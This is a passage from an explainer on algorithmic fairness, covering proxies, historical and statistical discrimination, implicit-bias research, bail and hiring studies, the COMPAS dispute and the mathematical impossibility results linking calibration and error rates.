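Johnson's own answer, in *The hard proxy problem* (2025), is that a feature is a proxy when using it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination. This definition covers postcodes wherever discrimination shaped who lives where, and it covers Dr. R's test scores if discrimination led to the unequal preparation. It doesn't require a present-day correlation between the feature and the group. It probably excludes the Facebook group, since people with a genetic disease would want to support each other even in a perfectly just society.

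A third answer, which Hellman finds in American constitutional law, requires that someone chose the feature because of its link to the group. Almost no feature that an algorithm finds by itself would meet this requirement.

Hellman thinks that all three answers match how people really use the word, and that no further fact about proxies could settle which is right. In her view, people want to know whether to treat a feature as if it were the protected trait, which depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits. She also points out that Johnson tests her own theory against cases that feel morally dubious, so the theory may reflect a moral judgment after all.

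This seems right about Dr. R. The history of the test explains where the gap came from, but the department also has to decide whether it may hold the results of that history against Mary.

### Is an accurate prediction biased at all?

Defenders of the AMS could argue that its model, like a thermometer in a cold room, is not biased if it measures accurately, and that replacing it would not change what it measures. If women find work less often because employers discriminate, the employers are at fault, and leaving the gap out of the model's predictions would also remove evidence against them. Lopez partly agrees, since she thinks such a model could help diagnose discrimination.

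But the AMS planned to act on the reading by giving less help to the people with the lowest scores. Hellman's argument against this kind of decision, in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), is that someone who takes the effects of an earlier injustice as a reason to treat its victims worse adds to that injustice, even if other people committed it. In the 1990s, for instance, some American insurers refused life insurance to victims of domestic abuse because they were at greater risk of dying. The insurers had not caused the danger and may have estimated it correctly, but they added to the harm the victims had already suffered.

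Hellman thinks other reasons can outweigh this one. An insurer that ignored every risk with an unjust cause might go out of business. The argument also applies less to people whose bad prospects were not caused by injustice. Suppose two job seekers are in group C, one because employers discriminate against her and the other because he fell off a ladder. He seems to have as good a claim to a training course as she does. If so, compounding injustice is only part of what is wrong with cutting help to group C.

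The thermometer comparison also fails because a thermometer does not change the temperature. Allhutter and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which people with low scores get less help, find less work and so produce records that justify low scores. If 24 per cent of a group would find work with full support and 20 per cent without it, and the AMS withdraws the support, the next model will accurately predict 20 per cent. Checking predictions against outcomes would not reveal that the policy had lowered the group's chances. The loop's strength depends on how much the support helps, so it would be weak if the AMS was right that its programmes did little for group C.

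Both sides in this argument can accept that the gap began with an injustice, but people often disagree about that too. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about, such as mathematical ability, from what anyone can observe, such as a test score. Someone who assumes that "what you see is what you get" treats a gap in scores as a gap in ability. Someone who assumes that "we're all equal" thinks the groups have the same ability and that the gap comes from how the test measures it. The scores alone cannot show who is right, because both assumptions fit them.

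Historical bias fits neither assumption neatly, since it concerns gaps that the data measure correctly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) handles it with a further assumption, that groups have equal potential. Under this assumption, women might have the same potential as men but be less prepared for a mathematics degree after years of worse teaching. An accurate test would show this difference. People who assume equal potential would call the result historically biased, while those who accept the observed differences as fair grounds for unequal treatment would not. People can disagree about the AMS's deduction for care duties in the same way. The AMS's records could show that women with such duties found work less often, but not how many of them would have shared the caring differently given a real choice.

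## Human prejudice and how it gets into data

Some of the data in the last section accurately described an unjust world, but the people who rated job candidates may have given women lower scores than they deserved. *Prejudice* is an unjustified attitude or belief about a group, conscious or not, that affects how people treat its members.

A belief about a group can be unjustified in more than one way. Johnson (2024), in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, discusses the belief that men are dangerous. One person might hold it because he thinks men share an inner nature that makes them violent. Another might have picked up a pattern without knowing what causes it. Johnson argues that belief in an inner nature is warranted only if that nature exists, and that reliance on a pattern is warranted only if the pattern holds.

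So someone can get the numbers right and still be prejudiced. In the version of Mary's story where only 20 of the 100 women succeeded, Mr. T could quote the figure correctly and still be wrong to attribute it to women's natural ability, because the others failed when senior mathematicians would not supervise or hire them.

### Cognitive bias and noise

Prejudice is easy to confuse with *cognitive bias*, a systematic error in how people judge or reason. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in the 1970s. Rebecca Brown, on the Practical Ethics blog, describes one of their best-known examples. People read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student, and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second answer, but it can't be more likely, because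 every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how likely something is by how well it matches their picture of a type.

People can make this mistake without disliking feminists or bank tellers. But the same shortcut could contribute to prejudice, for instance if an evaluator rates Mary by how closely she resembles his picture of a mathematician.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, accuses researchers of seeing systematic biases where there is only random error, or no error at all. He also denies that real biases are as hard to correct as optical illusions. In one study he cites, 160 gynaecologists had to work out how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. Only 21 per cent got it right when the information came as probabilities. After the researchers taught them to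 translate probabilities into counts of people, 87 per cent did.

In an example from Gigerenzer, 10 of every 100 people have a disease, and nine of those 10 test positive. Nine of the 90 healthy people also test positive, so half of the positive results are correct.

Shortcuts can even improve accuracy. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports cases where people do better by ignoring some of their information, much as the researcher with the noisy measurement did better by halving that measurement. So a departure from a textbook rule isn't always a fault. The original errors were still real, since about four in five of the gynaecologists got the answer wrong before their training.

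Judgments also vary unsystematically, and this scatter is called *noise*. For example, tutors might give an application that deserves 70 marks anything from 50 to 90, with an average of 70. (This scatter would count as variance in the formula for squared error, where "noise" meant something else.) Noise is unfair to an applicant who happens to get a harsh tutor, but by itself it doesn't disadvantage one group relative to another.

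Now suppose the tutors give the same application an average of 70 under a man's name and 65 under a woman's. A larger panel would average out the random differences between tutors' marks, but it would not remove the five-mark gap if the tutors share the attitude that causes it.

### The dispute over implicit bias

Ms. O sincerely believes in equality but finds Mary unsuitable, which is an example of *implicit bias*. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) compares two people who claim to have no preference. One keeps taking apples and leaving the pears, while the other keeps reading articles by men and leaving similar articles by women. Both have an implicit preference, but most people would call only the reader biased, because no moral norm requires anyone to treat apples and pears equally.

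Psychologists disagree about how well the implicit association test and similar measures capture these preferences. A useful test should predict how people behave. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 people. After allowing for the overlap between implicit measures and direct questions, they found that implicit measures contributed 0.14 and direct questions 0.11. Both effects are small on this scale, where 1 would mean that behaviour rises exactly in step with the score.

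A later study found that direct questions about racial attitudes predicted discrimination far better than implicit measures did. Researchers who disagreed about the implicit measures designed the study together and published it as *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026). They gave 2,114 white Americans direct questions, several implicit measures, and laboratory tasks in which participants could discriminate. Participants' own reports explained about 45 per cent of the variation in discrimination, and the implicit measures explained about a further 2.5 per cent.

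The collaborators accept that these results can be read optimistically, because the implicit measures pick up something that people don't report, or pessimistically, because they pick up very little of it and researchers learn much more by asking. *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* (Corneille and Gawronski, 2024) argues for asking.

Critics also doubt that the various implicit tests measure the same thing. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) points out that other implicit measures tend to agree poorly with the implicit association test. When two tests do agree, it may be because of their design. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) compares them to two thermometers left in direct sunlight, which agree because the sun has distorted both readings.

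A test score is therefore weak evidence about why Ms. O rejected Mary. It could suggest that she has the association, but not that the association determined her decision. It is also unclear how far laboratory results apply to admissions offices. The 2026 study's agreed recommendation is that researchers next look at organisations where people have to answer for their decisions.

### Discrimination from dislike and from group averages

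Economists usually start from decisions and ask what could explain them. In 1957, Gary Becker proposed that some people act as if dealing with a certain group costs them money. Economists call this *taste-based discrimination*.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, apply the idea to police searches. An officer gains 1 if a search finds contraband, and every search costs him *c*. He therefore searches anyone whose chance of carrying contraband is at least *c*. A prejudiced officer gains an extra amount, *τ*, from searching members of one group, so he searches them when

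chance of carrying contraband ≥ *c* − *τ*

If *c* is 0.3 and *τ* is 0.1, the officer searches most people when the chance of finding something is at least 30 per cent, but searches members of that group when it is at least 20 per cent. The lower threshold may reflect dislike, but a false belief that the group is more dangerous could lead to the same searches.

In the early 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described *statistical discrimination*, which needs neither dislike nor false beliefs. Say that an employer sees each applicant's test score but knows that the test is unreliable. The sensible estimate of someone's ability lies between her score and the average for people like her. Suppose that group A averages 70 and group B averages 60, and that the employer gives the score and the average equal weight. Two applicants who both score 80 then get different estimates:

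- The applicant from group A gets (80 + 70) / 2 = 75.
- The applicant from group B gets (80 + 60) / 2 = 70.

The sensible modeller in the university example did the same thing when she lowered the failure rate for the small school. If the averages are right, this employer will make smaller errors overall than one who relies on the scores alone.

An employer can also treat groups with the same average differently if the test is less reliable for one of them. Suppose both groups average 60, and the employer gives an applicant's score a weight of 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, with the remaining weight on the group average. A score of 80 becomes 76 for an applicant from A and 68 for one from B. A score of 40 becomes 44 for A and 52 for B. The test's lower reliability for group B therefore hurts its strong applicants and helps its weak ones.

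Statistical discrimination can be unfair even when it is accurate. An applicant from group B may be as able as her rival from group A but lose marks because of how other members of her group did. She can't change their results, which an earlier injustice may have caused. American law often forbids the practice. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) notes that bail judges are not allowed to discriminate by race even where race helps predict risk.

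An employer who relies on a well-supported average is not prejudiced as defined here, but one who relies on a mistaken average may be, and the two can look the same to an outside observer.

### An experiment with invented job applicants

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, looked for discrimination by sending 83,643 fictitious applications to 108 very large American companies between 2019 and 2021. They chose entry-level jobs and, for most of these jobs, sent four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. They used a first name only if more than 90 per cent of the people with that name were of one race. A computer assigned education, work history and other details at random.

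Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for other details. The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

Roughly a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, with about one expected to be a false alarm. Men and women did equally well on average, but companies varied widely, and discrimination against men at some offset discrimination against women at others.

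The experiment measures unequal treatment, "however motivated". An employer who dislikes Black people and one who relies on a belief about average productivity could make the same choices about the applications. Names can also suggest how rich or educated someone's parents are. Kline and colleagues checked for this by comparing names within each race and sex, and found no detectable differences in contact rates. The results cover only the first response to an application, so they could miss discrimination at interviews.

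Traag and Waltman define bias as an unjustified direct causal effect. Assigning names at random is a good way to establish the effect. Whether the effect is justified is an ethical question, which they think cannot be settled with data.

### Bail decisions in New York

Researchers can't send fictitious defendants to court, so Arnold and colleagues studied 595,186 real decisions made by 268 New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. Among cases from the same courts and times, judges released white defendants before trial 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants.

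Such a gap can arise even if judges treat equally risky people equally. Suppose 30 of 100 white defendants and 40 of 100 Black defendants would miss court or get arrested again if released. A judge releases 80 per cent of those who would behave and 50 per cent of those who would not, whatever their race. She will release 56 + 15 = 71 white defendants and 48 + 20 = 68 Black defendants, a gap of three percentage points.

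To find out how much of the real gap came from differences in risk, the researchers needed to know how many defendants in each group would misbehave if released. But nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, which is the selective labels problem again.

Arnold and colleagues relied on the rota that assigns judges to court sessions, which in effect gives each judge a random share of the defendants. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be the true rate for each group. No judge does this, but some come fairly close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent. They estimated that about 35 per cent of white defendants and 44 per cent of Black defendants would miss court or get arrested again if released.

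With these figures they could compare white and Black defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. A gap of 4.2 points remained, 62 per cent of the original 6.8. Two other ways of extending the trend gave 5.4 points. The result depends on the extrapolation, but the gap would disappear only if the estimate for Black defendants were about 52 per cent instead of 44. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the study exaggerates the risk Black defendants pose and understates the discrimination.

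The 4.2 points can include prejudice, statistical discrimination and the effects of rules that don't mention race. To separate some of these, the researchers estimated the risk of releasing defendants whom judges had only just decided to release. A judge who holds everyone to the same standard should accept the same risk from Black and white defendants. In their model, about 65 per cent of white borderline defendants would misbehave, compared with 58 per cent of Black ones, so judges were apparently willing to take bigger risks on white defendants.

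This test cannot distinguish dislike from a false stereotype. It could also count a judge as biased for being harsher on people caught with crack cocaine than on people caught with powder, if the form of the drug correlates with race but doesn't predict misconduct, though she might never think about race. The evidence for different standards is weaker than the evidence for the release gap, because it requires more assumptions and the estimated difference in standards is only about twice its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance.

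The model's estimates also showed signs of statistical discrimination. Black defendants had a higher average risk, and judges' information about them was less precise. A judge who held everyone to the same standard would pass the borderline test, but she could still treat defendants unfairly by releasing equally risky people at different rates because of what she assumed about their groups.

### Two ways into the data

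Prejudiced decisions can affect a model by changing the labels or by changing which cases have labels. Suppose two groups have 100 drivers each, and 20 drivers in each group carry contraband. Police search 20 drivers from group A and find 10 carriers. They search 50 from group B, on weaker suspicion, and find 15.

A developer could use these records to train at least three different models:

| What the model predicts | Drivers used for training | Score for A | Score for B |
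|---|---|---|---|
| Whether police search the driver | All | 20% | 50% |
| Whether police search the driver and find contraband | All | 10% | 15% |
| Whether a search finds contraband | Only those searched | 50% | 30% |

The model that predicts searches learns to imitate police decisions, so it reproduces their prejudice in full. Rambachan and Roth note that developers often train hiring software the same way, on employers' past decisions.

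The model in the middle row uses what police actually found, but it counts every unsearched driver as clean. It misses 10 of the 20 carriers in group A and only 5 in group B. Some medical programs have the same weakness because they treat untested patients as healthy.

The last model learns only from drivers whom police searched, and it gives group B the lower score. Prejudice affected which drivers are in its data, but not whether a search found anything. In group A, police searched only the most suspicious drivers, so half of those searched were carriers. In group B, they also searched many drivers they had little reason to suspect, and most of those were not carriers.

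### When a model reverses the prejudice

Rambachan and Roth call this last result *bias reversal*, and they prove that it holds quite generally. Their argument splits the model's prediction for a group into two parts:

predicted rate = true rate + average extra risk of the drivers searched

The extra risk comes from things officers notice but don't record, such as a driver's nervous behaviour. For group A the prediction is 20 + 30 = 50 per cent, and for group B it is 20 + 10 = 30 per cent. As officers become more prejudiced against group B, they search people who look less suspicious, and the extra risk shrinks. If they searched all 100 drivers in group B, they would find 20 carriers, and the prediction would be exactly right. The prediction for group A would not change if officers kept to the same standard for that group.

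In hiring, by contrast, prejudice leaves fewer records of the group it harms. A manager who dislikes Black applicants hires only the strongest of them, so the Black employees in the records do unusually well. A model trained on employees' performance will then overestimate Black applicants in general and recommend more of them. If mathematics departments had held women to a higher standard than men, the women they admitted should also have done better than the men, provided senior mathematicians treated them fairly. A program that compared success rates would then favor female candidates.

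In the hiring case, more prejudice makes the model's predictions for Black applicants more biased in the statistical sense but also more favorable, so reducing false predictions and treating the group better are separate goals.

Rambachan and Roth tried this on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped pedestrians and sometimes searched them. They estimated how likely each real search from 2008 to 2013 was to find contraband, using details such as age and location as well as the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then removed searches whose estimated likelihood fell below a cut-off, which they set lower for African Americans to imitate prejudice. Finally, they trained new models without giving them the officers' reasons.

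As the researchers increased the prejudice, the model that learned from what searches found put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the two models that used data on everyone, searched or not, put more of them there. The experiment supports the mathematics with realistic data, but the researchers created the prejudice themselves, so it doesn't show that real police records would have the same effect.

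The result rests on several assumptions:

- Outcomes are known only for the people selected, as with searches, loans and jobs.
- Prejudice works by changing the standard for one group. Stereotypes that distort judgment in other ways might have different effects.
- Decision-makers use relevant information that the model cannot see. Their judgments may contain some random noise, as long as it meets certain mathematical conditions.
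- The recorded outcome is true. If officers planted contraband on 10 of the innocent drivers they searched in group B, the recorded rate would rise from 30 to 50 per cent and the advantage over group A would vanish.

The proof also assumes that the model has unlimited data and is given people's race, or can infer it from other features. If race is neither given nor inferable, the reversal may fail. Suppose the model's only input is the neighbourhood a driver was in, and the weakly suspected drivers from group B were all in a neighbourhood where most drivers belong to group A. The extra searches that found nothing would then lower mainly group A's scores. Removing race from the inputs can therefore undo an effect that would have helped the group facing discrimination.

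The theorem compares models trained on more and less prejudiced searches, and it also does not imply that the reversed predictions are fair. In the driver example, both groups carry contraband equally often, so a police force that followed the scores of 50 and 30 per cent would search group A too much. By the same reasoning, an employer who deliberately lowers the standard for a disadvantaged group could end up with a model that underrates that group compared with a model trained on even-handed hiring.

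## Fairness measures that cannot all be met

The imaginary bail judge in the last section treated equally risky people equally, and detained 29 of 100 white defendants and 32 of 100 Black defendants. Critics could still accuse her of bias against either group. They could say she was biased against Black defendants because she detained more of them, or against white defendants because a larger share of the white detainees would have behaved if released (14 of 29, compared with 12 of the 32 Black detainees).

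The two complaints rest on different measures of fairness. To compare such measures, researchers treat each decision as a prediction. The judge *flags* the people she detains, and the outcome she tries to predict is misconduct. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 30 per cent of white defendants and 40 per cent of Black defendants.

| Measure | Meaning | White | Black |
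|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged people as a share of the whole group | 29% | 32% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of people without the outcome who are flagged | 14/70 = 20% | 12/60 = 20% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of people with the outcome who are missed | 15/30 = 50% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged people who have the outcome | 15/29 = 52% | 20/32 = 62.5% |

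*Demographic parity* requires flagging the same share of each group. The judge does not meet this requirement, and her PPV also differs across groups, but her false positive rate and false negative rate are each the same across groups.

Another measure, *calibration within groups*, applies to risk scores. A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, *x* per cent of the people with a score of *x* per cent have the outcome. Without this, a score of 30 per cent might mean a higher risk in one group than in another, and a judge would have a reason to consider a defendant's group as well as the score.

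Demographic parity is the easiest of these to check. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that checking it doesn't require a reliable record of who really has the outcome, while checking error rates does. No such record exists for real bail judges, because of the selective labels problem.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts have used to help decide bail, sentences and parole. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using a questionnaire that doesn't ask about race. In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the program misjudged Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate but in very different ways.

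ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and checked whether police had arrested each person again within two years, which they counted as reoffending. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their counts give these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
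|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be scored as higher risk, and white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to be scored as low risk.

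Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the program was equally accurate for both races because about 60 per cent of the people it flagged in each group reoffended. The company, as quoted by ProPublica, called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ. Other researchers found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

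Both sets of figures could be right because they have different denominators. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided the 805 by all 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45 per cent. Northpointe's measure divides the 805 by all 2,174 Black defendants whom the program flagged, which gives 37 per cent. For white defendants, the same two calculations give 23 and 41 per cent. Black defendants who did not reoffend were therefore more likely to be flagged than white defendants who did not reoffend, although a flag was slightly more likely to be wrong for a white defendant.

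Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low and preferred 7. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the error rates were still far apart at that cutoff.

A more serious problem was that ProPublica's data processing left too many reoffenders in the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected the error, and the overall reoffending rate fell from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction also changes the positive predictive values (PPVs), but it barely affects the error rates. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate only from people who did, so neither depends much on how many people from each group are in the data.

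Even after the data are corrected, an arrest is still a proxy label for a crime. As in the New York bail study, uneven policing would distort the arrest records, and therefore both ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that the disagreement was built into the arithmetic. Consider a group of *N* people with base rate *p*.

1. *pN* people have the outcome, and the program catches a share 1 − FNR of them. It therefore flags *pN*(1 − FNR) people correctly.
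2. A share PPV of all flags are correct and a share 1 − PPV are wrong. The number of wrong flags is therefore the number of correct ones multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. (1 − *p*)*N* people don't have the outcome. Dividing the number of wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate.

*N* cancels out, which leaves

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, only the first factor on the right differs between them. Their false positive rates must therefore differ, unless every flag is correct or the program catches nobody.

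Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and a program has a PPV of 75 per cent and an FNR of 25 per cent in both. In group A, the program correctly flags 375 of the 500 people who will reoffend. Because its PPV is 75 per cent, it also wrongly flags 125 of the 500 who will not, an FPR of 25 per cent. In group B, it correctly flags 225 of the 300 who will reoffend and wrongly flags 75 of the 700 who will not, an FPR of 10.7 per cent.

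A court that finds this unfair could flag more people in group B until the false positive rates match. If the FNR stays the same, it has to flag another 100 harmless people:

| | Group A | Group B, equal PPV | Group B, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 375 | 225 | 225 |
| Wrongly flagged | 125 | 75 | 175 |
| FNR | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| FPR | 25% | 10.7% | 25% |
| PPV | 75% | 75% | 56.25% |

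Nobody in group A gains from this change, and flags in group B become much less reliable. The court could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 10.7 per cent. To keep the PPV at 75 per cent, the program could flag only about 161 of group A's 500 reoffenders, which raises that group's false negative rate to 68 per cent.

A court could get equal error rates by setting a separate cutoff for each group, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Two defendants with the same score might then get different decisions because of their race.

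The identity accounts for much of what ProPublica found. The base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With those rates, a program with equal PPVs and equal FNRs for the two groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9.

The gap in false positive rates can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the maximum is two years longer than the minimum, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months more, on average, than white defendants who would not. If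 the court instead used high scores to offer people help, a higher false positive rate could be an advantage for the group that has it.

### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes/no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

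- The score has calibration within groups.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The second and third conditions are versions of equal error rates for scores. The theorem is that no score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

A short calculation shows why. Let people with the outcome have an average score of *a*, and people without it an average score of *b*. The average score in a group with base rate *p* is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Calibration makes this average equal to *p*, since the scores have to add up to the number of people with the outcome. Rearranging gives

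*b*/(1 − *a*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so *p* must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.

In the example with base rates of 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B, suppose that reoffenders in both groups have an average score of 70. A calibrated program must then give people who do not reoffend an average score of 30 in group A and about 13 in group B.

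The result holds for any method of producing scores, including human judgment. Whether people ought to meet these conditions is a separate question.

Demographic parity conflicts with the other measures for simpler reasons. A calibrated score averages 50 in group A and 30 in group B, so the scores can't have the same distribution in both. Equal error rates don't produce demographic parity either. If both groups have the same error rates, then

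gap in share flagged = gap in base rates × (1 − FNR − FPR)

With an FNR and an FPR of 25 per cent, the gap is 20 × 0.5 = 10 percentage points. The table above shows the same gap, since the program with equal error rates flags 500 people in group A and 400 in group B. The gap disappears only if 1 − FNR equals FPR. The program then flags people who do not reoffend at the same rate as those who do, so its flags are useless for predicting reoffending.

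The conflict disappears when groups have equal base rates. A developer can equalise the rates in the training data by resampling, but this doesn't change the base rates of the people who will apply. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues that tried resampling. The result appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10 per cent remained when the researchers measured it with data from an audit study, the kind of experiment that Kline and colleagues ran with invented applicants.

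### How close a program can get

Few people would insist that two error rates match exactly. If group B's base rate were 45 per cent instead of 30, with the same PPV of 75 per cent and FNR of 25 per cent, its false positive rate would be 20.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in group A. A court that accepted differences of up to five percentage points could regard all three measures as met.

Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that seemingly incompatible fairness measures can be met together much more often than people had believed. They show mathematically that slightly relaxing the requirements makes many models acceptable on such measures. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, report that Bell and colleagues' experiments on real data also support this, and that more accurate models had more room to satisfy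 several measures at once.

This is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. In its approximate version, a score that nearly meets all three conditions must either predict nearly perfectly or be used on groups with nearly equal base rates. The more difference people will tolerate, the further the score can be from perfect prediction or the groups from equal base rates. In the original example, the base rates were 20 points apart and the false positive rates were 25 and 10.7 per cent, a gap of 14.3 points, which is too large for a tolerance of five points.

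Elzayn and Goldin worked out how much unfairness is left to distribute. Their result assumes that the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. If *D* is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it, then

miscalibration + imbalance = average squared error × *D*

Miscalibration is the weighted average difference in outcome between members of the two groups who have the same score, and imbalance is the weighted average difference in score between those who have the same outcome. The weights are larger where there are more people and where both groups are well represented. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

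In the running example, group A has 500 of the 800 reoffenders and 500 of the 1,200 other people, so *D* is 0.625 − 0.417 = 0.208. If the average squared error is 0.18, the budget is 0.0375. A developer who removes all of either the miscalibration or the imbalance will have 0.0375 of the other. If better data cut the average squared error to 0.12, the budget falls by a third, to 0.025.

Developers can have to give up accuracy to improve a single fairness measure, but on this account a less accurate program has more total unfairness across the measures. Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data. As they added features, their models became more accurate and the total shrank. When they applied standard methods for making programs fairer, improving one measure usually made another worse, and the total tended to grow.

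The total can be misleading, though, because it adds positive and negative amounts. Miscalibration that favors a group can cancel out imbalance that harms it, leaving a small total even when both problems are large. The calculation also takes the labels as given, so a program that gets better at predicting arrests has a smaller budget even if the arrests were unfair.

Greater accuracy may also be out of reach. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that some disparities remain even when the data are clean. If nobody could predict outcomes in one group with an error rate below 20 per cent, but a good program could reach 5 per cent in another, equalising the error rates would mean getting at least 20 per cent of predictions wrong in the second group too. Disparities can also arise because a model is too simple to represent the pattern in one group, and more data will not fix that.

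The conflict is also less rigid when the outcome is a quantity. Elzayn and Goldin give an artificial example, restated here with exam marks. Marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a program's only input is whether each student will score above 50. It predicts 75 for those who will and 25 for those who won't. One group makes up 90 per cent of the upper half and 10 per cent of the lower half, and within each half, marks are unrelated to group. The groups' average marks are then 70 and 30, and the program's predictions are far from perfect. But students given the same prediction have the same average mark in both groups, and students with the same mark always get the same prediction. A court that predicted the number of future offences, instead of whether there would be any, might therefore face a milder conflict, though Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict returns under fairly natural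 conditions.

### Why a longer checklist doesn't settle it

These disputes are older than COMPAS. By the end of the 1970s, researchers who studied school and job tests had several rival definitions of a fair test and had shown that these conflicted. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, ask whether only particular combinations of measures conflict or whether any list does. The name comes from the Pokémon slogan, "gotta catch 'em all".

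According to one theorem, a program that passes a finite list of fairness measures is never guaranteed to pass the next one. Suppose every applicant in one group scores 50, while half the applicants in another group score 0 and half score 100. Both groups average 50, so they pass a check that compares average scores. But an employer that hires everyone above 60 will hire nobody from the first group and half of the second. Adding the hiring rate to the list would catch this case, but other groups could pass both checks and differ in some further way.

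The proof represents all the differences between the two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each fairness measure tests one direction in that space, and the groups pass if the arrow has no length in that direction. A finite list of measures leaves infinitely many directions untested. If the groups differ at all but pass every test on the list, the arrow must point in an untested direction, and a new measure for that direction will show a difference. The argument holds even when base rates are equal.

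Smola and Smola call whatever the checks miss "residual unfairness". The term is strong, because some of the missed differences between groups may not matter to anyone. The theorem also describes the worst case, and on the COMPAS data the difference remaining after the two most informative checks was too small to measure. Someone who only cares about a limited family of measures can check them all. The theorem is a better argument against treating a passed checklist as proof of fairness than against using checklists.

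### When people respond to the rule

So far each group's base rate has been fixed, but people may behave differently once they know how a program will treat them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who choose whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing that a program will then judge them on imperfect evidence.

Suppose a tax office's program lets 75 per cent of honest taxpayers and 25 per cent of cheats avoid an audit, whichever group they belong to. Being honest then raises a person's chance of avoiding an audit by 50 percentage points. If avoiding an audit is worth $200 to her, being honest is worth $100, and she will be honest if it costs her less than that.

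Suppose honesty costs everyone in a second group $100 more, perhaps because their tax affairs are more complicated. Fewer of them will be honest, so the base rates will differ and the conflict between equal error rates and equal PPVs will return. The tax office can remove it by making it more valuable for the second group to avoid an audit. If avoiding an audit is worth $400 to them, honesty is worth $200, and the same share of each group will be honest. The base rates will then be equal, so the program can have both equal error rates and equal PPVs.

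This creates a new inequality, because the same decision now has different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty prove that this inequality is unavoidable when one group has uniformly higher costs. In other cases, the consequences can sometimes also be made equal, but the program may then have to discourage honesty to make the groups match.

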